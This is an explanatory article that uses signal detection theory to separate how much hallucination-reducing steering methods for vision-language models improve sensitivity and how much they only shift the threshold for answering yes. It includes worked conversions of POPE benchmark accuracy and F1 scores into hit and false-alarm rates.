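# Trading fabrication against omission when steering multimodal models

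## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

A multimodal large language model takes an image, usually with a written question or instruction, and produces text about it. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small trained interface converts them into a form that a language model accepts as input, and the language model writes its answer one word at a time. Two tasks are common throughout research on these models. In captioning, the model describes the whole image and must choose what to mention. In visual question answering, it answers a question about a particular thing, often a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a dog in the picture?"

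Suppose someone gives a model a photo of their fridge and asks whether there is any milk. If there is none and the model answers yes, the error is a fabrication, an assertion of content that is not in the image. If a carton is partly visible behind the orange juice and the model answers no, the error is an omission, which means the model denies or leaves out content that is in the image. Captions can contain the same errors, such as listing milk when there is none or leaving out a visible carton.

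In this literature, "hallucination" mostly means fabrication. Bai and colleagues name both fabrication and omission but report that studies pay little attention to coverage, the share of an image's objects that a description mentions. They attribute this to people minding invented content more. In a contest for describing film clips, human judges cared more about correctness than specificity, and missing objects are harder to notice. But what judges notice is a poor guide to harm. Someone checking a photo of a dish for nuts would much rather the model invent nuts than miss them, and a blind person who relies on captions can't spot either error.

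Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. It does this by altering the model's activations (the numbers computed at each layer), its attention (how strongly each part of the input influences the next word) or its output probabilities (the chance assigned to each candidate for the next word).

Many steering methods aim to reduce fabrication, and many of them increase omission. If a method halves how often a model reports milk in fridges that have none, the model may have become better at detecting milk, or it may just say yes less often. The fabrication count is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a second measurement and some theory.

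### Evidence, a threshold and four outcomes

Signal detection theory deals with yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, starts with the example of a foggy night when you hear what might be footsteps, half see an outline, and have to decide whether someone is there. The theory assumes that these clues combine into one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is approaching. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next with the fog, the light and the noise in the observer's nerves.

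For a model and its fridge photos, one candidate for this number is the margin by which the model favours the word "yes" over "no" just before it answers. Take a thousand photos of fridges without milk and record the margin for each. Most values will be low. A few will be high, because a white bottle of yoghurt or a reflection in the glass resembles a carton. Then take a thousand photos of fridges with milk. Most values will be high, and some will be low, because the carton is small, dark or half out of view. Drawn as two histograms on one scale, the results form two humps that overlap. The standard version of the theory treats both as normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, with the same width. (Real evidence can break the equal-width assumption, which complicates the calculations.)

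No cut-off on the scale separates the two humps cleanly, but the model still has to answer. The theory describes the model as answering yes above a threshold and no below it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | Hit | Miss (an omission) |
| Object absent | False alarm (a fabrication) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of present objects that the model asserts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of absent objects that it asserts. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F determine every entry in the table.

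Raising the threshold lowers both F and H, because fewer of the empty fridges and fewer of the fridges with milk clear it. While the two humps stay fixed, moving the threshold can't reduce both errors at once. Moving the humps apart would reduce both, because the evidence would then distinguish milk from no milk more clearly.

A "no" is therefore also weak evidence about what the model registered. Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, made this argument about psychology experiments in which researchers treat a stimulus as invisible because people report not seeing it. Under signal detection theory, such a report shows only that the evidence fell short of that person's threshold, and a more lenient threshold would have changed some of those reports to "yes". Likewise, when a model says there is no milk, the encoder may have picked up nothing, or it may have picked up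 a fair amount of evidence that fell just short of the threshold.

### Sensitivity, criterion and the ROC curve

Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in units of their width (the standard deviation). The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive c indicates caution, and a negative c indicates readiness to assert.

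Nobody needs to see the humps to calculate either number. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Now put the centre of the "absent" hump at zero. If a share F of that hump lies above the threshold, the threshold stands at −z(F). If a share H of the "present" hump lies above the same threshold, the centre of that hump is z(H) further up. Adding the two distances gives the separation:

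d' = z(H) − z(F)

Subtracting half of d' from the threshold's position, to measure it from the midpoint, gives the criterion:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

(Landy measures c from the centre of the "absent" hump instead, which makes his values larger by half of d'.)

In an invented example, a model is asked about 100 objects that are in a set of images and 100 that are not. It says yes to 90 of the present objects and 20 of the absent ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d' is about 2.12 and c is about −0.22, which indicates a slight bias toward saying yes. After steering, the model says yes to 80 of the present objects and 10 of the absent ones. Steering has halved fabrications from 20 to 10 but doubled omissions from 10 to 20, so it would look like a success if only fabrications were counted. The formulas now give d' = 2.12 and c = +0.22, meaning that the model distinguishes present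 from absent objects as well as before but needs more evidence to say yes.

If the steering had reduced fabrications to 10 and kept the 90 hits, it would have produced a real gain, raising d' to 2.56.

Sliding the threshold along, with d' held at 2.12, produces a whole family of results:

| Criterion c | Hits per 100 present | Fabrications per 100 absent | Omissions per 100 present |
|---|---|---|---|
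| −1.00 | 98 | 48 | 2 |
| −0.22 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 86 | 14 | 14 |
| +0.22 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| +1.00 | 52 | 2 | 48 |

These pairs, plotted with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, lie on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each level of sensitivity has its own curve. At d' = 0 the curve is the straight diagonal, where the model answers yes equally often whether or not the object is there. As d' grows, the curve bows towards the top left corner, where there is every hit and no false alarms. A deployed system runs at one point on the curve for its sensitivity, called the operating point, which is set by its criterion.

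Because the curve bends, avoiding each further fabrication adds more omissions as the threshold rises. Moving from c = 0 to c = +0.22 removes 4 fabrications and adds 6 omissions, while moving from there to c = +1.00 removes 8 more fabrications and adds 28 omissions. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the number of omissions added per fabrication avoided is the ratio of the heights of the two humps at the threshold, which equals e raised to the power c × d'. That ratio is 1 at c = 0, about 1.6 at c = +0.22 and more than 8 at c = +1.00. A method that relies on caution alone to remove the last few fabrications will therefore add many omissions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how often the objects asked about are present.

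### Why one error rate is not enough

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, find the same difficulty in research on people who watch for rare events. People detect fewer events over a long watch, and researchers have commonly attributed this to failing attention. But the detection rate falls both when sensitivity drops and when the watcher becomes stricter about what counts as an event. The false-alarm rate can distinguish the two, since it rises when sensitivity drops and falls when the watcher becomes stricter. This test fails if false alarms were already rare, because their rate has little room to fall. Similarly, a fall in fabrications after steering is hard to interpret without the hit rate, because the model may have become more sensitive or only stricter.

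Overall accuracy does not solve the problem either. In the invented case, the model gets 170 of 200 answers right both before and after steering, so its accuracy stays at 85% and does not reflect the change. Accuracy can also differ when ability, as the theory measures it, is the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people tested on which faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and to half of the new ones. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, but both have a d' of 2, which means their memory is equally good by this measure. They differ because the second person is much more willing to say "old", with a criterion of −1.

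Two language models can have nearly the same accuracy but make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark that tests whether a text model correctly decides when to call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The Gemma model rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it had no reason to.

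Image models may assert things readily partly because of their training data. Bai and colleagues point out that the conversations used to teach these models to follow instructions are mostly about things that are in the picture, with few examples where the right answer is no. Several studies have found that models tend to answer yes to almost anything, probably as a result. A pure bias toward yes raises hits and false alarms together, so it is a matter of where the criterion is set. Correcting it would help a model that asserts too readily but harm one that is already too cautious.

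### From radar screens to hallucination

The oldest idea in signal detection theory is Gustav Fechner's 1860 proposal that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel heavier on one lifting than on the next, so that the pattern of a person's mistakes reveals how well they can tell two weights apart. Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, credits the mathematics to radar researchers of the early 1950s, who needed to pick out meaningful echoes from random noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the work was done in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers about ideal detectors and their colleague Wilson Tanner brought the ideas into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory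 of visual detection*, applied them to people looking for light signals against a uniformly lit background. David Green and John Swets set out the general theory in a 1966 textbook that researchers still cite, and from the 1970s medicine adopted ROC curves for judging diagnostic tests.

In signal detection theory, a false alarm happens when noise produces evidence as strong as a real signal would. The theory replaced an older view in which perception had a fixed limit and a person could only guess about a stimulus below it. Signal detection theory has no such limit. By its account, when an image model fabricates a fork beside a plate, it does so because the evidence for a fork was strong, not because it guessed blindly.

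*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, May 2026) proposes that researchers treat hallucination in general as a detection problem, as part of a broader argument for using the measuring tools of mathematical psychology to profile AI systems. A system must either assert or abstain, whether or not it has enough evidence to justify an answer. It may hallucinate because it cannot tell whether the evidence is sufficient, which is a failure of sensitivity, or because it asserts too readily, which is a failure of criterion. Excessive caution, where a system abstains although the evidence is sufficient, is a criterion failure in the other direction. The paper sets out a framework and offers no measurements of image models. Its choice between asserting and abstaining also differs from the choice in a yes/no question about a picture, because "no" is a claim about the image and can be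 wrong, whereas abstaining makes no claim.

Others have begun to measure this, mainly on text. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal and refusals as the "yes" response. In that study, system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Dong and colleagues steered five open models by adding a direction to their activations. Steering raised the share of cases in which Mistral-24B called a tool from 37% to 55% and moved its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three points. The criterion hardly moved in phi-4.

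A control that seems to move only the threshold, or criterion, can also change sensitivity (d'). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) examined temperature, the setting that governs how randomly a model picks its words, and found that changing it shifted the criterion and altered sensitivity. A steering method's effect on d' should therefore be measured in each case rather than inferred from its designer's description.

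### The strongest models and the models that researchers steer

The best current models rarely get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 text and image questions. The questions are simple for people, but were built from ones that at least one earlier model got wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be correct every time across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on visual perception than on text.

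Models make more errors on harder visual tests. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, the best of eight models got 65.6% right within three attempts, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of the failures across the frontier models in the study, and misjudged depth was the leading cause for each of them.

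These scores show that vision remains a weak point, but they do not separate fabrications from omissions. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. A model that answers five may have counted a mug that is not there or missed the steam above a real one, and either way the answer is marked wrong.

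Most steering experiments use much smaller models than these because altering activations or attention requires access to the inside of the network, which researchers have only when a developer publishes the model's weights. The models that Dong and colleagues steered on the tool-calling benchmark had about 8 to 27 billion parameters. A weak model with widely overlapping humps makes many errors of both kinds, so a shift in its criterion produces large changes in each. The same shift in a model that is nearly always right would change far fewer answers, and an experiment on the weak model cannot show how the strong model's sensitivity would respond. Calculating d' and c, however, requires only a model's answers to questions about present and absent objects, so outsiders can do it even for a closed model.

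## How steering changes what a model asserts

Before a model answers, it assigns a score, called a logit, to every word it might say next and turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes/no question, the margin m is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". A model that always picks the more likely word answers yes when m is above zero.

The effect of steering on a yes/no answer depends on how far it moves m, whichever part of the model it alters. If m shifts by the same amount for every image, only the criterion changes, but if the shift varies between images, sensitivity can also rise or fall.

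### The same shift for every image

The simplest kind of steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's activations whatever the image. Suppose it does so at the very end of the network, where the model reads its logits off the last activation, h. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so the margin is a weighted sum too: m = w·h + b, where w holds the weights for "yes" minus the weights for "no", and b is a constant. Adding a vector v with strength λ gives

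new m = w·(h + λv) + b = m + λ(w·v)

The added term does not contain h, so it is the same for every image. If it equals −0.5, the margin of every fridge photo falls by 0.5, and the model now outputs yes only where the old margin was above 0.5. The photos keep their ranking by evidence of milk, so the ROC curve does not change, and this kind of steering can only move the operating point along it.

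*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contains a more general version of this result. If a model represents a concept as a direction among its activations, adding that direction shifts the concept's log-odds by an amount that depends on the steering strength but not on the input. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a similar derivation for a simplified language model, in which steering adds a fixed vector to the logits. In real networks the result is only approximate, even at the last layer, because most models rescale the activation to a standard size before computing the logits, and the rescaling differs between images.

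If a vector only adds a constant to the margin, adding a constant to the logit of "yes" would have the same effect. Dong and colleagues tested this on text models. They used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, and chose a constant for the answer word's logit in the same way. The constant did as well in 19 of 20 cases, even though they added their vector about 60% of the way through the network.

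### Vectors added earlier in the network

Most methods add their steering vector well before the last layer. The later layers are nonlinear, so the same vector can change the margin a lot for one image and hardly at all for another.

Suppose the shift is larger by Δ, on average, for images that contain the object than for images that do not. Suppose it also varies from image to image, for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of s. If both numbers are in units of the humps' width and the shifts follow a bell curve, the new sensitivity is

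new d' = (d' + Δ) / √(1 + s²)

For a model with a d' of 2.12, unrelated variation of s = 0.5 lowers d' to 1.90 if Δ is zero. To keep d' at 2.12, the shift would have to be about 0.25 larger on images with the object than on images without it. A fixed vector carries no information about the particular image, so any gain must come from later layers making better use of the information the image already supplied.

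The same vector can push in opposite directions on different inputs. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports experiments on a small text model in which a vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, right or wrong. But a shift that depends on the input does not necessarily change sensitivity. If steering scaled up every margin by the same factor, ranking the images by margin would give the same order as before.

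Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested a fixed vector on a model that grades earthquake-damaged buildings from photos. Unsteered, the model flagged 27% of the unsafe buildings and none of the others. Zhou derived the vector from the model's activations on frightening scenes, after screening out pictures of disasters and damaged buildings. Adding it raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged to 76%. The criterion fell from +1.35 to −0.16, and d' fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The fall in d' is uncertain because the test had only 65 buildings, 37 unsafe and 28 not. The unsteered model raised no false alarms, which makes z(F) infinite, so Zhou added half a case to the counts. Under the same correction, a single false alarm would have put the unsteered d' at about 1.03, the same as the steered value.

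The methods that add vectors differ mainly in where the vector comes from. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, observed that about 15% of a vision encoder's output features change a lot when the image gets noisier. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced fabrication, but doing this for every new image would be slow. Their method, visual and textual intervention (VTI), computes its vectors in advance from 50 examples:

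- For the visual vector, it hides random patches in several copies of an image, averages the encoder's activations over the copies and subtracts the activations for the intact image. It keeps the main direction that these differences share across the examples.
- For the textual vector, it takes pairs of captions for the same image, one accurate and one into which a GPT model has written false details. It subtracts the activations for the false caption from those for the accurate one, and again keeps the main shared direction.

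When the model runs, VTI adds the visual vector at every layer of the encoder and the textual vector at every layer of the language model. The visual vector acts before the language model receives the image, so its effect passes through the whole network and can vary most from image to image.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, had a model describe labelled photos. If a sentence named an object missing from the photo's labels, they marked every word in it as fabricated. Their vector runs from the average activation on fabricated words to the average on the rest. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart about 82% of the time from activations in the middle layers, so there is a real difference to steer along, although the labels are coarse. For each new word, the method runs the model once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and combines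 the results:

new logit = (1 + a) × logit(vector added) − a × logit(vector subtracted)

Here a sets the strength of the contrast. If the vector moved every margin by a constant k, the two runs would give m + k and m − k, and the combination would be m + (1 + 2a)k. The shift would be larger but still constant, so it would change only the criterion. When the effect is not constant, the contrast magnifies the part that reverses with the vector's sign but leaves distortion common to both runs at its original size. This fits Su and colleagues' reason for the extra run, which is to keep the vector itself small.

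In *SAVE*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found their vector with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large dictionary. They asked the model 10,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture, half of them about absent objects, and recorded which features were active. They then picked the feature whose activity was most concentrated in the correct answers. SAVE adds this feature's direction, at a chosen strength, to the activations for the user's question. It adds the same direction for every photo, whether or not the object is present, so this is another fixed vector.

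Park and colleagues checked whether SAVE favours one answer on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image, half of them about absent objects. On average, steering corrected 37 wrong yeses and 41 wrong noes in each of the benchmark's three sets of questions, and they concluded that it favoured neither answer. The count leaves out right answers that steering made wrong, so it can't show whether the model now answers yes more often.

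Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, object that VTI uses the same vectors for every input. They sorted example questions into four groups by meaning and computed a vector for each group. Their method adds the vector of the group closest in meaning to the user's question, plus another vector based on the difference between clean and noisy images. The choice of group depends on the question, not the picture, so on a benchmark where every question has the form "Is there a fork in the image?", the method may pick the same group's vector nearly every time.

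### Subtracting a distorted image

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the model's logits for an image with its logits for a noisy copy. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed a model a photo of a black banana with increasing amounts of noise. As the noise increased, "black" became less likely and "yellow" and "green" overtook it, because the model relied more on what bananas usually look like. Noise also made models more likely to fabricate objects that are common in training data or that usually accompany something in the picture.

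VCD treats the answer to the noisy copy as a measure of these habits and subtracts it. For each new word, it runs the model on both versions and computes

new logit = (1 + a) × logit(image) − a × logit(distorted image)

The model then chooses its word from the new scores. Leng and colleagues set a to 1.

The subtraction alone can promote an absurd word merely because its probability in the comparison run is tiny, as Huang (2026) explains in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.2% with the clean image and 0.0001% with the noisy one. At a = 1, its new weight is 0.002² / 0.000001 = 4. A sensible word with probabilities of 60% and 50% gets 0.6² / 0.5 = 0.72 and ranks lower. VCD's plausibility constraint therefore discards every word whose probability with the clean image is below a fraction β of the top word's. Leng and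 colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the cut-off 6% in this example and removes the absurd word.

On a yes/no question, VCD gives each image its own threshold. The new margin is (1 + a) × m(image) − a × m(distorted image), so the model answers yes when

m(image) > a / (1 + a) × m(distorted image)

At a = 1, the threshold is half the distorted image's margin. Suppose that margin is always −2, because the model can't detect milk in the distorted image and favours "no". The threshold is then −1 instead of 0, and the model answers "yes" for some fridges where it would otherwise have answered "no". It finds more real cartons but also fabricates more, although VCD is meant to reduce fabrication. If the distorted image's margin were always +2, the threshold would be +1 and the model would answer "yes" less often. As a grows, the threshold approaches the distorted image's margin, and the model answers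 "yes" whenever the clean image favours "yes" more than the distorted one does.

When the distorted margin varies between photos, VCD can also change the photos' order. Suppose a carton of milk stands on an office shelf, where milk is unusual. The margin is −0.5 for the clean photo and −2 for the noisy one. For a fridge with no milk in it, the margins are +0.5 for the clean photo and +2 for the noisy one. Without steering, the model gets both wrong. VCD at a = 1 changes the margins to +1 for the shelf and −1 for the fridge, so both answers are right.

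But a noisy copy can also preserve real evidence. A carton large enough to show through the noise might have a margin of +1 in both the original and the noisy image, while a fridge with no milk has −0.2 in the original and −2 in the noisy one. The model was right about both, but VCD leaves the carton's margin at +1 and raises the fridge's to +1.6. The model now reports milk where there is none, with a higher margin than for the real carton. Habits can be useful evidence too, since milk is more common in fridges than on office shelves.

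The plausibility constraint limits how many answers VCD can change. At β = 0.1, it discards "no" when "yes" is more than ten times as likely (m above about 2.3) and discards "yes" when m is below about −2.3, so only answers between those values can flip. The constraint also prevents random slips when a system draws words in proportion to their probabilities, as Leng and colleagues' system did. When Su and colleagues ran VCD on COCO photos with the open model LLaVA-1.5, it added about four points of accuracy under random drawing and almost none when the model always took the most likely word. Preventing random slips may explain this difference.

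### Changing attention

To produce each word, a model runs many attention heads in parallel in each layer. Each head compares the current activation with every part of the image and text and gives each part a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and takes a weighted average of the information in those parts. Raising the image's scores therefore reduces the influence of the text, including the words the model has already written.

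Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) compare two methods of this kind in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*. PAI strengthens attention to the image and contrasts the logits with those from a run without the image. SPIN weakens the attention heads that attend least to the image. In the paper's tests, SPIN left four in five heads unchanged and scaled the rest down to a tenth.

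The effect of extra attention depends on what the image contains, so these methods can change sensitivity. Whether sensitivity rises or falls is hard to predict, because increasing attention to the whole image increases attention to the white yoghurt bottle as well as the carton. In one of Jana and colleagues' examples, the unsteered model correctly described people flying kites in a park, but the model steered with PAI added a giraffe statue and a boat.

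### Steering only when a gate opens

Jana and colleagues' method, BRACS, steers only when attention to the image is weak. At each word, it computes a grounding score g in each layer it can steer. This is the average attention score of the image's parts before the scores are converted into weights. They found that a low grounding score predicts fabrication. In 500 captions, about 28% of the object words generated with the least attention to the image (the bottom ninth) were fabrications, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with more attention.

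If g is at or above a set level τ, BRACS does nothing. If g is lower, it adds the smallest change to the activation that brings g back up to τ. Since g is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, that change has an exact formula:

change = (τ − g) × u / |u|²

Here u is the list of weights, which depends on the image. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers set τ to −5, so an activation that scores −7 gets twice the correction of one that scores −6, given the same u.

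A gate also makes errors, because it applies a threshold to uncertain evidence. About 72% of the object words in the group with the least attention were correct, so a gate that opened for that group would steer the model unnecessarily in most cases. If the other eight groups all had fabrication rates near 11%, a gate that opened only for the bottom group would also miss about three quarters of the fabrications.

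A gate that opens for the wrong images can lower sensitivity even if the steering itself only shifts the criterion. If a gate unrelated to the content leaves half the photos at a criterion of +1.00 and moves the other half to −1.00, the model with a d' of 2.12 has hit rates of 52% and 98%, which average to 75%, and false-alarm rates of 2% and 48%, which average to 25%. These averages correspond to a d' of 1.35. The evidence in each photo is as good as before, but the model now applies different thresholds to photos regardless of their content.

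Changing τ also changes how readily the model says yes. Jana and colleagues tried several values on POPE's hardest questions, whose absent objects often appear alongside something in the picture. They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines the hit rate with the share of yes answers that are correct. Because about half the questions concern present objects, these two scores imply the hit and false-alarm rates:

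| BRACS setting on LLaVA-1.5 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 8% |
| τ = −5 | 80% | 13% |
| τ = −4 | 87% | 25% |
| τ = −3 | 88% | 29% |

Raising τ made the model find more objects but also fabricate more. Even at the chosen setting of −5, the gate stayed closed in only about 16% of layers, so BRACS was steering most of the time. When steering began at the network's first layer instead of layer 12, the hit rate fell from 80% to about 51% and the false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 21%. Moving a threshold can't make both errors worse, so the model had become less able to tell present objects from absent ones.

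*Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradual gate that works the other way round, so its token-level steering is strongest where the next word depends most on the image. For each word, the model computes its probabilities with and without the image, and the gate converts the difference into a steering strength along an S-shaped curve. The curve's midpoint and width are two additional settings. The steering vector runs from words that depend little on the image to words that depend on it heavily, and training on answers that people have corrected refines it. Running the model twice roughly doubles the time per word.

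Zhang and colleagues chose this design because most words in a caption hardly depend on the image, so steering all of them does needless damage. If a model writes "fork" mainly because it often follows "plate", with little attention to the image, BRACS would steer that word but token-level steering might not. However, Zhang and colleagues found that fabricated object words received more steering on average than correct ones, which suggests that many fabrications arise where the image has a strong influence.

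### Choosing the strength

Researchers usually set the steering strength by trial and error. Liu and colleagues tried ten values for each of VTI's two vectors. Yin and colleagues searched 726 combinations of two strengths and the number of attention heads. Park and colleagues set SAVE's strength separately for each benchmark, using 10 for POPE and 15 for captions on the same model. Jana and colleagues chose BRACS's settings on POPE's hardest questions, then reported results on some of the same questions. Settings chosen this way suit one mix of questions and one scoring method, both of which may differ in deployment.

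A search that counts only fabrications will keep favoring more caution, since a model that answers no to everything never fabricates. A captioning model can similarly fabricate less by mentioning fewer things. When Zhang and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 at a fixed strength, the share of mentioned objects that were fabricated fell from 12.0% to 4.1%, but coverage also fell, from 50.3% to 44.5%. With the gate, the fabricated share was similar, at 3.8%, but coverage was 51.8%, a difference that the fabrication figures alone would not show.

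Scores that count both fabrication and omission still favour a particular balance between them. In the BRACS tests, a τ of −4 scored higher than no steering on F1 (82.3 against 82.1) but lower on accuracy (81.2 against 83.6). F1 does not count correct answers that something is absent, so it favours a model that answers yes more readily.

For each text model, Dong and colleagues chose the strength that moved the criterion furthest toward acting while keeping sensitivity (d') within 25% of its original value. This limit is loose, since a fall in d' from 2.12 to 1.59 would raise both error rates from 14 to 21 per hundred at a criterion of 0. Always steering toward action lowered the average of the hit and correct-rejection rates in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing the direction and strength from fifty labelled examples lowered it in only one. Some small effects may also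 be products of the search for the best strength. The shift in phi-4 did not replicate when they chose the strength on half the examples and measured the shift on the other half.

Huang points out that testing a steering method at only one strength hides trade-offs. A developer can instead record hits and false alarms at several strengths, plot them as a curve, and compare it with the curve from adding different constants to the logit of "yes". If the curves coincide, the method has only shifted the model's criterion for answering "yes", and adding a constant is an easier way to do that.

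## Computing sensitivity and criterion from yes/no answers

Steering papers that test on POPE usually report accuracy and F1 rather than d' or c. A reader can still calculate d' and c from those scores because POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built the benchmark from 500 photos in COCO, a collection in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. They wrote six questions about each photo, all of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three concern objects that the labels list. The other three concern objects missing from the labels, and there are three ways of choosing them:

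- Random: any missing objects.
- Popular: the missing objects that are most common across the whole collection.
- Adversarial: the missing objects that most often accompany what is in the photo, such as a fork where there is a dining table.

Each way gives a set of 3,000 questions. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) notes that the three sets share 1,500 questions about present objects. A model's hit rate should therefore be the same in all three, and only its false-alarm rate should differ. A larger version, described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), draws on two more photo collections and has 27,000 questions.

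### From published scores to hit and false-alarm rates

Like accuracy, F1 depends on both sensitivity and the criterion. At a d' of 2.12, F1 is 80 when the criterion is −1.00 and 68 when it is +1.00. A model that answers yes to everything has no sensitivity but still gets an F1 of 66.7, as MultiModal-GPT did in the original POPE tests. A model that found 45% of the present objects and fabricated 1% of the absent ones would get a lower F1, 62, despite a d' of 2.20.

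With equal numbers of present and absent objects, accuracy is (H + 1 − F) / 2 and the share of yes answers, or yes-rate, is (H + F) / 2. Adding and subtracting these gives

H = accuracy + yes-rate − 0.5

F = yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5

When a paper gives F1 but no yes-rate, H = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1), with F1 written as a fraction, and F = H + 1 − 2 × accuracy.

The original POPE paper gives accuracy and yes-rates for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models it tested. The last four columns follow from them:

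| Absent objects | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 55.2% | 93.9% | 16.5% | 2.52 | −0.29 |
| Popular | 81.4% | 62.6% | 93.9% | 31.2% | 2.04 | −0.53 |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 69.0% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 1.64 | −0.68 |

Sensitivity falls because the absent objects become harder to tell from present ones. The criterion c also falls, even though the model and its threshold stay the same. This is because c measures the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. Harder absent objects shift their distribution up, which raises the midpoint and leaves the threshold further below it. Values of c are therefore comparable only on the same questions.

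How often a model answers yes also depends on what the question is about. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) added questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. With randomly chosen wrong answers, InstructBLIP answered yes to 55% of object questions and 37% of attribute questions. Its criterion was about −0.2 for objects and +0.4 for attributes, so a correction that made it answer yes less often to object questions could easily make it worse on attributes.

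### A worked case

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, noticed that models attend more to an image when the prompt asks for a description than when it asks something else. They averaged the difference in each attention head's output over 1,000 examples. Their method adds that average to the 100 heads that best distinguish the two kinds of prompt. To show that CAST reduces a bias toward yes, they published full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two of the POPE sets, from which d' and c follow directly:

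| POPE set | False yeses (of 1,500) | Wrong noes (of 1,500) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, unsteered | 274 | 140 | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Popular, CAST | 120 | 223 | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random, unsteered | 197 | 160 | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random, CAST | 83 | 210 | 2.68 | +0.26 |

CAST changed both d' and the criterion. If only the criterion had changed on the popular set, with d' still at 2.23, the model would have given about 147 false yeses and 264 wrong noes. By this estimate, the stricter criterion accounts for 127 of the 154 fabrications that CAST removed. The higher d' accounts for the other 27 and also prevented 41 omissions that the stricter criterion would have caused. On the random set, the unsteered model had hardly any bias toward yes, and CAST gave it a larger bias toward no.

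The main results in the same paper start from a different baseline, in which the unsteered model has an accuracy of 81.88% and an F1 of 80.06 on the popular set. These imply a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. CAST raises the hit rate to 85% and leaves the false-alarm rate at 9%, so d' still rises, from 1.95 to 2.41, but the criterion falls from +0.37 to +0.16. From this baseline, CAST appears to have shifted the model toward answering yes and reduced omissions rather than fabrications.

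The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The two sets share their questions about present objects, yet the unsteered model got 140 of them wrong in one and 160 in the other, which suggests that its answers varied by chance between runs. But chance can't account for a hit rate of 91% in one baseline and 73% in the other. Until someone finds the cause, it is unclear whether CAST raises or lowers the criterion.

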